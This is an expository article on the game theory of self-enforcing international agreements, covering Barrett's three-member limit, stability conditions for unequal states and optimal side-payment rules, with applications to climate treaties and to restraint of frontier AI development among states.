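# Coalition stability among unequal states when a few hold most frontier AI capability

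## The basic model: why agreements among equal states stay small

The theory of coalition stability is the part of game theory that studies who joins voluntary agreements and who stays in them. Economists developed it first for business cartels and then, from the early 1990s, for treaties on pollution and climate. A newer application is to agreements among states to hold back dangerous development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day. The parties to such an agreement would be very unequal, because a few states hold most of the chips, data centres and skilled people that these systems require. Models of unequal states build on a simpler model in which all states are alike. The best-known result of that simpler model is that no more than three states stay in an agreement, however many states there are.

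### Public goods without an enforcer

A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person's use doesn't reduce for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as global examples. An oil reserve that straddles a border meets neither condition. A satellite network meets only the second, because its owner can refuse service even though an extra user takes nothing from the others.

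It is hard to get anyone to provide such a good. Suppose a cut in emissions costs a state 100 and brings benefits worth 300, spread evenly over 30 states. The world gains 200 overall, but the state that made the cut gets back 10 and is 90 worse off. Each state therefore does best if the others make cuts and it makes none, which economists call free-riding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates two countries racing to build advanced AI. If both race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. If both pause for twelve months and continue safety research, it falls to 27 per cent. If only the leader pauses, it is 29 per cent, so the follower gets nearly all of the reduction in risk without pausing.

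The economist Scott Barrett used the prisoners' dilemma to illustrate this problem in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), prepared for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Two countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each is better off polluting whatever the other does, so both pollute, although both would prefer that neither did. In Barrett's example, a fine that lowers a polluter's payoff by 2 makes cutting the better choice for each country.

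But nobody can collect the fine. Courts enforce contracts within a country, but Barrett points out that a state injured by another can only go to the International Court of Justice, which can neither make the offender defend itself nor make it bear a punishment. States can also leave treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) notes that Canada pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. So a treaty has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that holds without an outside enforcer because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. No such agreement exists in the basic prisoners' dilemma, but a slightly richer game allows a little cooperation.

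### Joining, then contributing

*The Anti-Paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) sets out the richer game in two stages. In the first, all states announce at the same time whether they will join the agreement. Membership is open, so members cannot turn anyone away. In the second, each state chooses its contribution, which is anything it does at its own cost that benefits all states, such as cutting emissions. The states that joined form the coalition and choose the contributions that maximise their joint payoff. Each outsider maximises only its own payoff. A coalition of all states is called the grand coalition.

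Game theorists solve such a game backwards. They first find what every state would contribute under each possible coalition. Then they ask which coalitions would hold together, given that every state can foresee those contributions.

The payoff of a state *i* is what it gains from everyone's contributions minus what its own contribution costs:

$$\pi_i = b\,\alpha_i\,Q - \frac{c\,\beta_i}{2}\,q_i^2$$

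Here $q_i$ is state $i$'s own contribution and $Q$ is the sum of all contributions. The numbers $b$ and $c$ set the scale of benefits and costs and are the same for every state, while $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ belong to state $i$.

The first, $\alpha_i$, measures the state's stakes, or how much it gains from each unit of total contribution. Finus and McGinty treat it as the state's share of the world's benefit, so the shares add up to one. A country that lives by farming, forestry and fishing has high stakes in a stable climate because warming would hurt it badly, while a cool, rich country with little agriculture to lose has lower stakes.

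The second, $\beta_i$, sets how steeply the state's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises. Its inverse, $1/\beta_i$, is the state's capacity, meaning how much it can contribute at a given marginal cost. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* (Colmer, 2011) cites a 1998 estimate that the marginal cost of cutting greenhouse gases rises more than ten times as fast in Japan as in the United States, and more than fifty times as fast as in China. Countries that already use energy efficiently have used up their cheap cuts. In the model, Japan had low capacity and China high capacity, regardless of how much either would gain from a cooler planet.

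The square on $q_i$ means that doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. Benefits are linear, so a unit of contribution is worth the same to a state however much the others contribute. This assumption affects the model's results.

An agreement to restrain dangerous AI fits the same formula. A state contributes by slowing or giving up some of its own frontier development, and it bears that loss itself. Everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of disaster, since misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival AI firms that share this kind of risk, where a disaster ends the future profits of both. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

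From the payoff one can read off what each state will do. An outsider *j* weighs one more unit of contribution against its cost. The unit brings it $b\alpha_j$, and the marginal cost is $c\beta_j q_j$. It stops where the two are equal:

$$q_j = \frac{b\,\alpha_j}{c\,\beta_j}$$

That is its stakes times its capacity, scaled by $b/c$. A member *i* of coalition *S* does the same sum with one change. It counts what the unit brings to every member:

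$$q_i = \frac{b}{c\,\beta_i}\sum_{k \in S}\alpha_k$$

A member's contribution is thus the coalition's combined stakes times the member's own capacity. Each state that joins adds its stakes to the sum and so raises every other member's contribution. An outsider's contribution does not depend on the coalition, so it is the same whether the agreement has two members or fifty.

Finus and McGinty prove that in this game every new member raises total contributions and the total payoff of all states, so the grand coalition is the best outcome for the world. They also prove that every new member makes the remaining outsiders better off, so staying outside becomes more attractive as the agreement grows.

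### The two tests of stability

The tests for which coalitions hold come from a paper on price-fixing. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The other firms, the fringe, sell as much as they like at the cartel's price and always earn more than cartel members. D'Aspremont and colleagues saw that a member that leaves shrinks the cartel and so lowers the price it will then receive. It should therefore compare its current profit with that of a fringe firm facing a cartel one member smaller. Earlier writers had missed this step and inferred that cartels must fall apart, since each member would rather be in the fringe.

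They called a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no fringe firm would gain by joining. A stable cartel is both. They proved that at least one stable size always exists when the number of identical firms is finite. With a continuum of infinitely small firms, no stable size exists, because one firm's exit does not change the price.

Replace firms by states and held-back output by contributions, and the tests carry over. A coalition *S* is internally stable if each member's payoff is at least its free-rider payoff, which is what it would get if it left while the other members kept cooperating. The coalition is externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. In symbols, with $\pi_i(S)$ for the payoff of state *i* when coalition *S* forms, the internal test is

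$$\pi_i(S) \ge \pi_i(S \text{ without } i) \quad \text{for every member } i$$

and the external test is

$$\pi_j(S) \ge \pi_j(S \text{ with } j) \quad \text{for every outsider } j.$$

### Equal states: why the number is three

If all states have the same stakes and the same capacity, each gains the same amount $w$ from one unit of contribution ($b\alpha$ in the formula above), and each state's marginal cost has the same slope $k$ ($c\beta$). An outsider contributes $w/k$, and each member of a coalition of *m* states contributes *m* times as much, $mw/k$.

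Take one member that is thinking of leaving. If it goes, it cuts its own contribution from $mw/k$ to $w/k$, a drop of $(m-1)w/k$. The $m-1$ states it leaves behind now count one state fewer when they add up their joint benefit, so each of them cuts its contribution by $w/k$. Together that is another drop of $(m-1)w/k$. Total contributions fall by $2(m-1)w/k$, and since each unit is worth $w$ to the state that left, leaving costs it

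$$\frac{2(m-1)\,w^2}{k}.$$

On the other side it saves money. The cost of contributing was $\tfrac{k}{2}(mw/k)^2$ and is now $\tfrac{k}{2}(w/k)^2$, a saving of

$$\frac{(m^2-1)\,w^2}{2k}.$$

The member stays if the loss is at least as large as the saving. Both contain the factors $w^2/k$ and $m-1$, since $m^2-1 = (m-1)(m+1)$. Cancelling them leaves $4 \ge m+1$, or $m \le 3$.

That condition does not depend on the size of the stakes, the slope of the costs, or the number of states in the world. Outsiders contribute the same whatever the coalition does, so their contributions add equally to both sides of the comparison and cancel. The limit of three arises because the punishment for leaving grows in proportion to the size of the coalition, while the saving from leaving grows with its square.

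Barrett's FAO report works the case through for ten countries, with $w = 10$ and $k = 0.25$. Rearranged so that each member's payoff stands next to its free-rider payoff, some of Barrett's figures are:

| Members | Contribution of each member | Payoff of a member | Its payoff if it left | Payoff of all ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 44,800 |
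| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 6,200 | 74,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 7,000 | 8,600 | 94,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | 32,600 | 200,000 |

In a coalition of two, each member would lose 200 by leaving, while in a coalition of four, each would gain 600. A member of the grand coalition would gain 12,600 by leaving, even though every member is more than five times as well off as it would be with no agreement.

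A member of a three-state coalition gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves. Barrett assumes that an indifferent state joins, as do Finus and McGinty, so the stable coalition has three members. Under the opposite assumption it would have two. A fourth state would stay out, because it earns 6,200 outside and would earn 5,600 inside. In the cartel paper, d'Aspremont and colleagues had worked through an example with a straight-line demand curve and quadratic costs, and found that the only stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms.

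The mechanism produces some cooperation without threats. When a state leaves, the others cut back their own contributions because doing so is now in their joint interest, so the punishment is credible. But it is also mild, which weakens any agreement that relies on it.

### The paradox of cooperation

In Barrett's example, cooperation among three states raises the world's payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12 per cent of the gain that the grand coalition would bring. The algebra above gives this share for any number *N* of equal states as $12(N-2)/\big(N(N-1)^2\big)$. Three states achieve the whole gain in a world of three, 45 per cent in a world of five, about 3 per cent in a world of twenty, and about 0.03 per cent in a world of 195, roughly the number of countries. These percentages follow from the formula and are not estimates for any actual treaty. They do show that, in the model, an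 agreement limited to three members achieves very little when there are many states.

The gap in total payoff between full cooperation and none is $w^2N(N-1)^2/2k$, so it is largest where many states share the problem, each cares a lot about it, and contributing takes few resources. The world most needs an agreement in these cases, but a coalition of three closes almost none of the gap.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, drew the general lesson that the literature calls the "paradox of cooperation". As Finus and McGinty state it, either the stable coalition is small, or it is large but full cooperation improves so little on no cooperation that there was little need for the coalition. Barrett reached this pessimistic conclusion both in a model of membership like the one above and in an infinitely repeated game. In the repeated game, states can punish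 a defector later, but only with punishments that they would not wish to renegotiate when the time came.

The formula with three members always gives a small coalition, so it never shows the second half of the paradox. That half appears when each further unit of contribution is worth less than the last. In the FAO report's model with such benefits and quadratic costs, the stable coalition can include anywhere from none to all of the countries, depending on the parameters. When many countries are involved, a large coalition holds only if the gap is very small.

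The size of a stable agreement depends on the payoff function. Barrett finds that it has two members when benefits per unit are constant and marginal cost climbs without limit as a state nears its maximum possible contribution. When benefits flatten and marginal cost is constant, he finds that no agreement is stable. Grabisch and colleagues survey three decades of this work and report that two or three members is typical, and that four is the most that quadratic benefits and costs allow in one well-known treatment. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a linear version of the prisoners' dilemma with many players and finds no fixed number. For some problems three countries are too many, and for others even 200 can sustain full cooperation. The sustainable number falls as the gains from cooperation rise, which is the same paradox as before.

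The order of moves also matters. Silva (2016), in *Self-Enforcing Agreements under Unequal Nationally Determined Contributions*, notes that the limit of three applies to games in which the coalition and the outsiders choose at the same time. If the members move first and the outsiders respond, the stable coalition can be larger and may include everyone. Moving first helps only if outsiders react to what the members do, and in the model with constant benefits per unit they never react.

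A deeper objection concerns the internal stability test itself, which has a departing state assume that all the others stay in. Grabisch and colleagues attribute the small coalitions entirely to this concept of stability. In an older rival tradition in game theory, one departure is assumed to break up the whole agreement. On Barrett's figures, nobody would then leave a coalition of ten, because a departing state's payoff would fall from 20,000 to 3,800. But a state considering exit has good reason to doubt that the other nine would disband, since they would earn 16,600 each by staying together and only 3,800 each by disbanding.

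Foresight, which Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis brought into the theory in 2006, falls between these assumptions. A state with foresight considers how many others will leave after it does. In the table, if one state leaves a coalition of five, one of the remaining four also gains by leaving, and the last three stay. The first state to leave would then get 6,200 outside a coalition of three, less than the 7,000 it had as a member. Foreseeing this, it stays, and the coalition of five is stable, though it was not when each state looked only one step ahead. The limit of three therefore depends on states being short-sighted, and an agreement among governments that expect exits to set off further exits could be somewhat larger.

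A small agreement is less of a problem when only a few states matter to the issue. The closing chapter of Barrett's report for the FAO, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, concludes that cooperation on problems involving only a few countries should be able to raise their total net benefits significantly, though this is not guaranteed. Its example of a success, the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, has four parties.

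The equal-states model also doesn't determine which three states would join. All ten countries in the example are alike, and each would rather be one of the seven outside, with a payoff of 6,200, than one of the three inside, with 4,600. Barrett thought this problem would ease once countries differ, because some then gain more from joining than others. But the analysis also becomes harder, as more than one stable coalition may exist and it matters a great deal which countries are in it.

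## Unequal states without side payments

Real states differ in how much they would gain from a joint effort and how much it costs them to contribute. Most economists who studied treaties used to expect these differences to make stable agreements even smaller. They reasoned that a coalition's members choose the contributions that are best for the group, so some members get less than a fair share of the gains and leave. Finus and McGinty call this belief a "coalition folk theorem" because economists had long accepted it without proof. They tested it in the two-stage game of joining and then contributing, letting stakes and capacity vary across states in any pattern. Without side payments, each member keeps the benefits that reach it and bears the full cost of its own contribution, and the folk theorem holds for most patterns of inequality but fails for one.

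### How much cooperation could add

Inequality also changes how much there is to gain. In Finus and McGinty's game, the difference between the world's payoff under full cooperation and its payoff under none is

$$\Delta\Pi = \frac{b^2}{2c}\sum_i \frac{(1-\alpha_i)^2}{\beta_i}$$

A state acting alone ignores the share of the world's benefit that goes to other states, $1-\alpha_i$. The formula squares this share, multiplies the result by the state's capacity $1/\beta_i$, and sums over all states. The gap in total contributions has the same form without the square.

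Finus and McGinty work out both gaps for a world of three states, and the table gives some of their cases. The contribution gap is in units of $b/c$ and the payoff gap in units of $b^2/2c$. The last column, derived from their formulas, gives the payoff gap as a share of the world's payoff under full cooperation.

| Case | Stakes | Cost slopes (a low slope means high capacity) | Contribution gap | Payoff gap | Payoff gap as a share |
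|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6 | 4 | 44% |
| Unequal stakes only | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6 | 5.8 | 65% |
| Unequal capacity only | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 101 | 67 | 44% |
| High stakes, low capacity | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 148 | 146 | 97% |
| High stakes, high capacity | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 77 | 40 | 26% |

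Unequal stakes alone do not change the contribution gap, but they raise the payoff gap from 4 to 5.8. (The working paper reports 5.48, but its formula gives 5.84.) Unequal capacity alone raises the payoff gap to 67, and the worst combination of unequal stakes and unequal capacity raises it to 146.

Much of this increase arises because Finus and McGinty keep the average slope of marginal cost fixed as they make the slopes more unequal, which raises the world's total capacity. Three slopes of one third give each state a capacity of 3, or 9 in all. The unequal slopes give capacities of about 75, 75 and 1, or 151 in all. When stakes are equal, the gap is proportional to total capacity, so spreading a fixed total unevenly would not change it.

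The last column removes this effect, leaving only the effect of how stakes and capacity are matched across states. The potential gain from cooperation is largest, at 97 per cent, where one state has nearly all the stakes and hardly any capacity, because the states that could contribute easily have little reason to. It falls to its lowest, 26 per cent, where the two states with the most to gain can also contribute the most, because those two already do a good deal without an agreement.

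### When a member stays

For a coalition without side payments, Finus and McGinty reduce the test of internal stability to one line. A coalition $S$ is internally stable if and only if, for every member $i$,

$$2\beta_i \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{\beta_j} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{\sum_{j \ne i}\alpha_j}{\alpha_i}\right)^2$$

where both sums run over the other members. Since $1/\beta$ is capacity, the left side is the other members' combined capacity divided by the member's own, and then doubled. It is large when the others can do a lot for this member and it can do little for them. The right side is the others' combined stakes divided by the member's own, and then squared. It is large when most of what the member contributes would benefit someone else.

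The derivation is short for a coalition of two, $i$ and $j$. While both belong, each contributes its capacity times their combined stakes, scaled by $b/c$. If $i$ leaves, $j$ stops counting $i$'s stakes and cuts its contribution by $(b/c)\,\alpha_i/\beta_j$. Each unit was worth $b\alpha_i$ to $i$, so this cut costs $i$

$$\frac{b^2}{c}\cdot\frac{\alpha_i^2}{\beta_j}.$$

State $i$ also cuts its own contribution, because it no longer counts $j$'s stakes. Its costs fall by $\frac{b^2}{2c\beta_i}\left[(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)^2-\alpha_i^2\right]$. It also loses the benefit that it got from its own extra units, which was $\frac{b^2}{c\beta_i}\alpha_i\alpha_j$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a net saving of

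$$\frac{b^2}{2c}\cdot\frac{\alpha_j^2}{\beta_i}.$$

The member stays if the loss is at least as large as the saving. Multiplying both by $2c\beta_i/(b^2\alpha_i^2)$ gives $2\beta_i/\beta_j \ge (\alpha_j/\alpha_i)^2$, which is the general condition with one other member. With more members the same steps apply, with sums over the other members replacing $j$'s stakes and capacity.

As with equal states, the scale factors and the outsiders drop out, so only the members' relative stakes and relative capacities count.

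Both members of a pair must pass the test, which requires the ratio of their capacities to lie between half and twice the square of the ratio of their stakes. A state with three times its partner's stakes needs between 4.5 and 18 times its partner's capacity. Below that range, the partner leaves because it does too much of the work for too little of the benefit. Above it, the larger state leaves for the same reason.

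For a coalition of any size, a rearrangement of the condition gives each member a ceiling. Let $s$ be a member's share of the coalition's stakes. It stays only if its share of the coalition's capacity is no more than

$$\frac{2s^2}{2s^2+(1-s)^2}.$$

A member with half of the stakes can hold up to two thirds of the capacity and still want to stay. This ceiling falls to a third for a member with a third of the stakes, and to 2.4 per cent for a member with a tenth. The members' shares of capacity must add up to one, so a coalition can be stable only if their ceilings add up to at least one. The ceilings add up to exactly one for three equal members and to 0.73 for four.

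### Which kinds of inequality hold a coalition together

A coalition of three equal states is therefore only just stable, and a difference in stakes alone or capacity alone is enough to make one of them leave. If three members have equal stakes, each has a ceiling of one third. When their capacities differ, one of them must hold more than a third, and it leaves. If they instead have equal capacity and different stakes, each holds a third, but the member with the lowest stakes has a ceiling below that, and it leaves. Finus and McGinty prove the general result that when states differ only in stakes or only in capacity, a stable coalition has fewer than three members unless it consists of three identical states.

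Even a coalition of three identical states can fail the external test if the outsiders differ enough from them. An outsider with at least 1.22 times the members' stakes would want to join because it would gain more from what the others did. So would an outsider whose marginal cost rises at least 1.5 times as steeply as theirs, because it would have to do little of the work. But once a fourth state joined, at least one of the original three would gain by leaving.

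A coalition is even less stable when a member has low stakes and high capacity, because that member contributes more than the others, since it can do so cheaply, but gains less. Finus and McGinty show that fewer than three states stay when those with high stakes have low capacity. They expect climate change to follow this pattern. Most industrialised countries place a high value on cutting emissions but face steeply rising costs, while most developing countries could cut cheaply but consider the problem less important. The last column of the table shows that cooperation could add the most in this case.

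The folk theorem fails when the states with high stakes also have high capacity. A state that does much of the work then also gets much of the benefit, which takes the place of a payment from the others. Finus and McGinty prove with a ten-state example that even the grand coalition can be stable. Two of the states have 43 and 41 per cent of the world's stakes and nearly all of the capacity, while the other eight have 2 per cent of the stakes each.

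| State | Stakes | Share of capacity | Ceiling on capacity | Left side of the condition | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large state | 0.43 | 52.2% | 53.2% | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| Second large state | 0.41 | 47.5% | 49.1% | 2.21 | 2.07 |
| Each of eight small states | 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.08% | 4,786 | 2,401 |

The coalition of all states is stable because no state would gain by leaving and there are no outsiders who could upset it. Total contributions rise from 8,029 units with no agreement to 19,155 with full cooperation, and the world's payoff rises by 51 per cent. With ten equal states, full cooperation would multiply the payoff by more than five, but only three states would stay in the coalition.

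Finus and McGinty say they chose extreme values. The two large states hold 84 per cent of the stakes and 99.7 per cent of the capacity, and the largest has about 1,250 times the capacity of any small state. The ceilings in the table add up to 1.03, which leaves little room for error. The first state would leave if its stakes were 0.42 and everything else stayed the same, or if it had 5 per cent more capacity. When the two large states are alike and the eight small ones are alike, no distribution of capacity can keep all ten in unless the large states together hold at least about 82.5 per cent of the world's stakes. Frontier AI capacity is similarly concentrated in two states, but the example also requires those two states to have most of the stakes.

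The eight small states add little to what the agreement achieves. By the model's formulas, a coalition of the two large states alone would secure 91.5 per cent of the gain that all ten secure together. The small states contribute only 64 of the 19,155 units. Their membership matters mainly because the large states then take the small states' stakes into account and contribute more. The coalition of ten is stable, but the two large states would have contributed about 42 per cent as much with no agreement.

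### Why other models find less

Before Finus and McGinty, most theorists who studied unequal states sorted them into two types. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, solved such a model for countries that choose how much to emit. Harm rises linearly with total emissions and the cost of cutting them rises with the square of the cut, so the model has the same structure as the contribution game. The two types differ only in the cost of cutting emissions in one version, and only in how much harm they suffer in the other.

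They found that without side payments, at most three countries stay in the coalition, all of the same type. When costs are unequal, a high-cost country stays in a mixed group only if the difference in costs is large, while a low-cost country stays only if it is small. Both conditions can hold only in a pair, which fails the external stability test because another high-cost country wants to join. The result agrees with Finus and McGinty's, since each version has inequality on one side only.

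Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge allowed one exception, a pair of countries, one of each type, when one suffers up to 1.41 times as much harm per unit of emissions as the other. Glanemann (2012), in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought*, a comment on the journal version of their paper, proved that this pair is not self-enforcing. The stability condition suggests why. Neither member wants to leave, because 1.41 is the square root of two, the edge of the band for a pair with equal capacity. But if there is a second high-harm country outside, it always gains by joining, and the low-harm member then no longer wants to stay.

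Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, found that large coalitions can be stable without side payments when two types of country differ in both how much they profit from emissions and how much they suffer from pollution. These coalitions must include countries that profit a lot from their emissions and suffer little from pollution. Such countries hardly contribute, so including them gains little. Pavlova and de Zeeuw conclude that, without side payments, a small coalition of countries that matter is always better than a large one of countries that don't.

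Finus and McGinty credit Pavlova and de Zeeuw with the first proof that a coalition of more than three states can be stable without side payments. They disagree with Pavlova and de Zeeuw about how much such a coalition can achieve, and attribute the difference to the use of only two types of state, which they think limits how unequal the states can be. That explanation is incomplete, because Finus and McGinty's own condition also allows a stable grand coalition with two types. For example, two identical large states with 0.42 of the stakes each and eight identical small states with 0.02 each can form one, provided that no small state has more than about a six-hundredth of a large state's capacity. This case depends on one type having just two members and on a very large gap in capacity between the types.

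The two results are also more similar than they seem. Eight of the ten members of Finus and McGinty's coalition have low stakes and little capacity, like those Pavlova and de Zeeuw describe. The coalition achieves a lot because the other two members are the states that matter.

A more serious difference is in how benefits change with total contributions. In all of these models, one more unit of contribution is worth the same however much others have done, so outsiders never react to the coalition. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, assume instead that harm rises with the square of total emissions. When members cut their emissions, each remaining unit does less harm, so outsiders emit more. This offsets part of the members' cuts and makes membership less attractive.

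In a model where two types of country differ only in how much harm they suffer from pollution, no stable coalition has more than two members. A stable pair can include one country of each type only if the types are almost identical. If the difference is larger, both members must be of the same type, and if it is larger still, there may be no agreement at all. In one example, five of ten countries are 2.2 times as sensitive to pollution as the other five, and no pair is stable. If all ten were of the less sensitive type, two of them would form a stable pair.

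Total emissions are still lower in the unequal world without an agreement, at 60 units, than in the equal world with one, at 66.7, because the five sensitive countries cut their emissions in their own interest. Whether two countries have an agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well the world is doing.

Diamantoudi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the ten-state example would hold under a different payoff function. They do not refute it, because their two types differ only in harm and never combine high stakes with high capacity. Finus and McGinty wrote that they "strongly believe" their qualitative results carry over to other functions, but they offered no proof. They subtitled their 2015 working paper "Diversity Pays!" and changed this to "Diversity may pay!" in the 2019 journal version.

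*Global Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2018) models countries that buy and sell fossil fuel. Its numerical analysis found that unequal climate damage tends to discourage full cooperation. When fuel is very abundant, full cooperation is never stable, however unequal the demand for fuel. When fuel is scarce enough, a little inequality in demand makes full cooperation harder, but a lot makes it stable. As with the ten states, only strong inequality of a particular kind helps.

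In all of these models, except perhaps Eichner and Pethig's, members maximise their joint payoff. That rule causes much of the trouble, because it assigns the most work to whoever can do it most cheaply, whether or not that state cares about the result. Finus and McGinty point to work, beginning with Hoel in 1992, on agreements that follow other rules. In some of these agreements, members vote on a uniform percentage cut and adopt the median or the smallest proposal. Uniform cuts waste money because they ignore differences in cost. But they share the gains more evenly and require less of everyone, so members have less reason to leave and larger coalitions can hold.

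### An agreement that forms one member at a time

In the standard game, all states announce at the same time whether they will join. Grabisch and colleagues instead model an agreement that starts with no members and changes one state at a time. At each step, a state can join or leave if it gains by doing so, and states with larger gains are more likely to move. The process ends when no state would gain by moving.

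Their example has four countries with economies of different sizes. Pollution harms the first three equally and does not harm the fourth. As in the model of Diamantoudi and colleagues, harm rises with the square of total emissions.

| Members | Total emissions | Payoff of country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.65 | 11.57 | 6.07 | 1.57 | 4.50 | 23.71 |
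| 1 and 2 | 14.40 | 11.78 | 6.28 | 2.56 | 4.50 | 25.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12.41 | 12.41 | 6.91 | 2.41 | 4.50 | 26.24 |
| All four | 11.25 | 13.41 | 7.91 | 3.41 | 3.08 | 27.81 |

Every path ends with a coalition of two of the three harmed countries, and total emissions are the same whichever two join. Emissions fall from 15.65 to 14.40, 28 per cent of the reduction that all four countries could achieve together. The third harmed country stays out because it gets 2.56 as an outsider and would get 2.41 as a member. Country 4 gains nothing from lower emissions, so it never joins an existing coalition. Finus and McGinty's condition gives the same result, because under it a state with no stakes would stay only if it bore no cost.

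Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, which can be a sum of money or damage to a country's reputation. If the penalty is at least 1.424, which is what country 4 would gain by leaving the group of four, no country wants to leave any coalition, so the grand coalition becomes stable.

But a cost of leaving does not give outsiders a reason to join. A cost of about 0.15 would hold the three harmed countries together, since each would gain only 0.14 by leaving. A pair of them would still not grow to three, because the third country loses by joining. Even with the cost at 1.424, only 19 per cent of the paths reach the grand coalition, and the rest end with two members as before. In every path that reaches it, country 4 joins first. The three harmed countries then gain by joining one after another, and the cost of leaving keeps country 4 in.

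Country 4 can take that first step in the model because an empty coalition has a payoff of zero by convention, so founding one counts as a gain of 4.50 even though the country already has that payoff. Its payoff then falls to 4.22 when the first harmed country joins and to 3.08 when all four are in, so a government that could foresee this would refuse to begin.

Grabisch and colleagues deal with the problem by dividing the coalition's total payoff according to what each country added when it joined. On average over the paths that lead to the grand coalition, country 4 receives 4.50, the same as it would outside, and the other three receive 12.94, 7.44 and 2.94. All three are better off than they would be inside or outside any pair. Each receives about 0.47 less than in the last row of the table, and together these reductions cover the 1.42 that country 4 would otherwise lose by being a member.

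## Side payments and the surplus that holds a coalition together

Grabisch and colleagues kept country 4 in their agreement by dividing the coalition's payoff so that the other three countries covered its loss. Such a transfer, in money or anything else of value, is a side payment. Payments among members add up to zero, so they don't make a coalition richer, but they can shift payoff from members that would gladly stay to members that would otherwise leave.

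### The coalition surplus

Whether payments can hold a coalition together depends on one number. Add up the members' payoffs, then subtract their free-rider payoffs. The result is the coalition surplus:

$$\sigma(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i(S \text{ without } i)$$

The coalition can divide its payoff so that every member gets at least as much as it would by leaving, if and only if the surplus is zero or more.

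In the three-state case from the previous section in which cooperation adds the most, one state has about 97 per cent of the stakes and a capacity of about 1. The other two each have just over 1 per cent of the stakes and a capacity of 75. The table shows the results of Finus and McGinty's formulas when all three cooperate, in units of $b^2/2c$.

| State | Payoff before payments | Free-rider payoff | Difference |
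|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, low capacity | 293.0 | 8.8 | +284.2 |
| Each of the other two | −71.0 | 2.0 | −73.0 |
| All three together | 151.0 | 12.8 | +138.2 |

Without side payments, the two high-capacity states would leave the coalition, because they do nearly all the work and care little about the result. Each will stay if it receives at least 73.0. The first state can pay both and still keep 147.0, compared with the 8.8 it would get by leaving. The world's payoff with no agreement is 5.0.

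### One rule, found three times

Economists arrived at the same rule for such payments in three separate lines of work. The first was by Eyckmans and Finus (2004), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*. The others were by McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, and Weikard (2009), in *Cartel Stability Under an Optimal Sharing Rule*. Each member first gets its free-rider payoff and then a share $\lambda_i$ of whatever surplus is left:

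$$\text{payoff of } i = \pi_i(S \text{ without } i) + \lambda_i\,\sigma(S)$$

The shares cannot be negative and must add up to one, but can otherwise take any value. Researchers call this the optimal rule because it stabilises every coalition that any other rule could.

The choice of shares has no effect on which coalitions are stable. If a coalition's surplus is zero or more, it is internally stable, because every member gets at least its free-rider payoff whatever its share. If the surplus is negative, no choice of shares can make it internally stable. External stability depends on the surplus the coalition would have if an outsider joined. The outsider's free-rider payoff in the enlarged coalition is exactly what it gets now, so it loses nothing by joining, and may gain, whenever that surplus is zero or more.

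Eyckmans and Finus called the scheme "almost ideal" because, of all the coalitions that payments can hold together (those whose surplus is not negative), the one with the highest total payoff for the world is always stable. If an outsider could join it without loss, the larger coalition would also have enough surplus and would have a higher total payoff, so the first coalition could not have been the best. The scheme is not fully ideal because the grand coalition may have a negative surplus, and then no payments among its members can hold it together.

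Finus and McGinty add that, in their game, allowing payments never lowers the best result a stable coalition can reach. A coalition that is stable without payments gives each member at least its free-rider payoff, so its surplus cannot be negative. Payments can make it unstable only by drawing in another member, which raises total contributions.

### Why older sharing rules can break a coalition

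Before this rule, economists divided a coalition's gains using methods borrowed from other parts of game theory. In its simplest form, the Nash bargaining solution gives each member the payoff it would get with no agreement, plus an equal share of the coalition's gain. The Chander-Tulkens rule also starts from the no-agreement payoff but divides the gain in proportion to members' stakes. The Shapley value gives each member the average amount it adds to the coalition across all the orders in which members could join.

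Colmer tested all of these sharing rules on five states that differ in both stakes and capacity. The Shapley value stabilised no coalition. The Nash rule stabilised one three-state coalition, which closed 30 per cent of the gap in payoff between no cooperation and full cooperation. The Chander-Tulkens rule stabilised a three-state coalition that closed 49 per cent. The optimal rule stabilised seven coalitions, and the best of them, consisting of states 2, 3, 4 and 5, closed 76 per cent.

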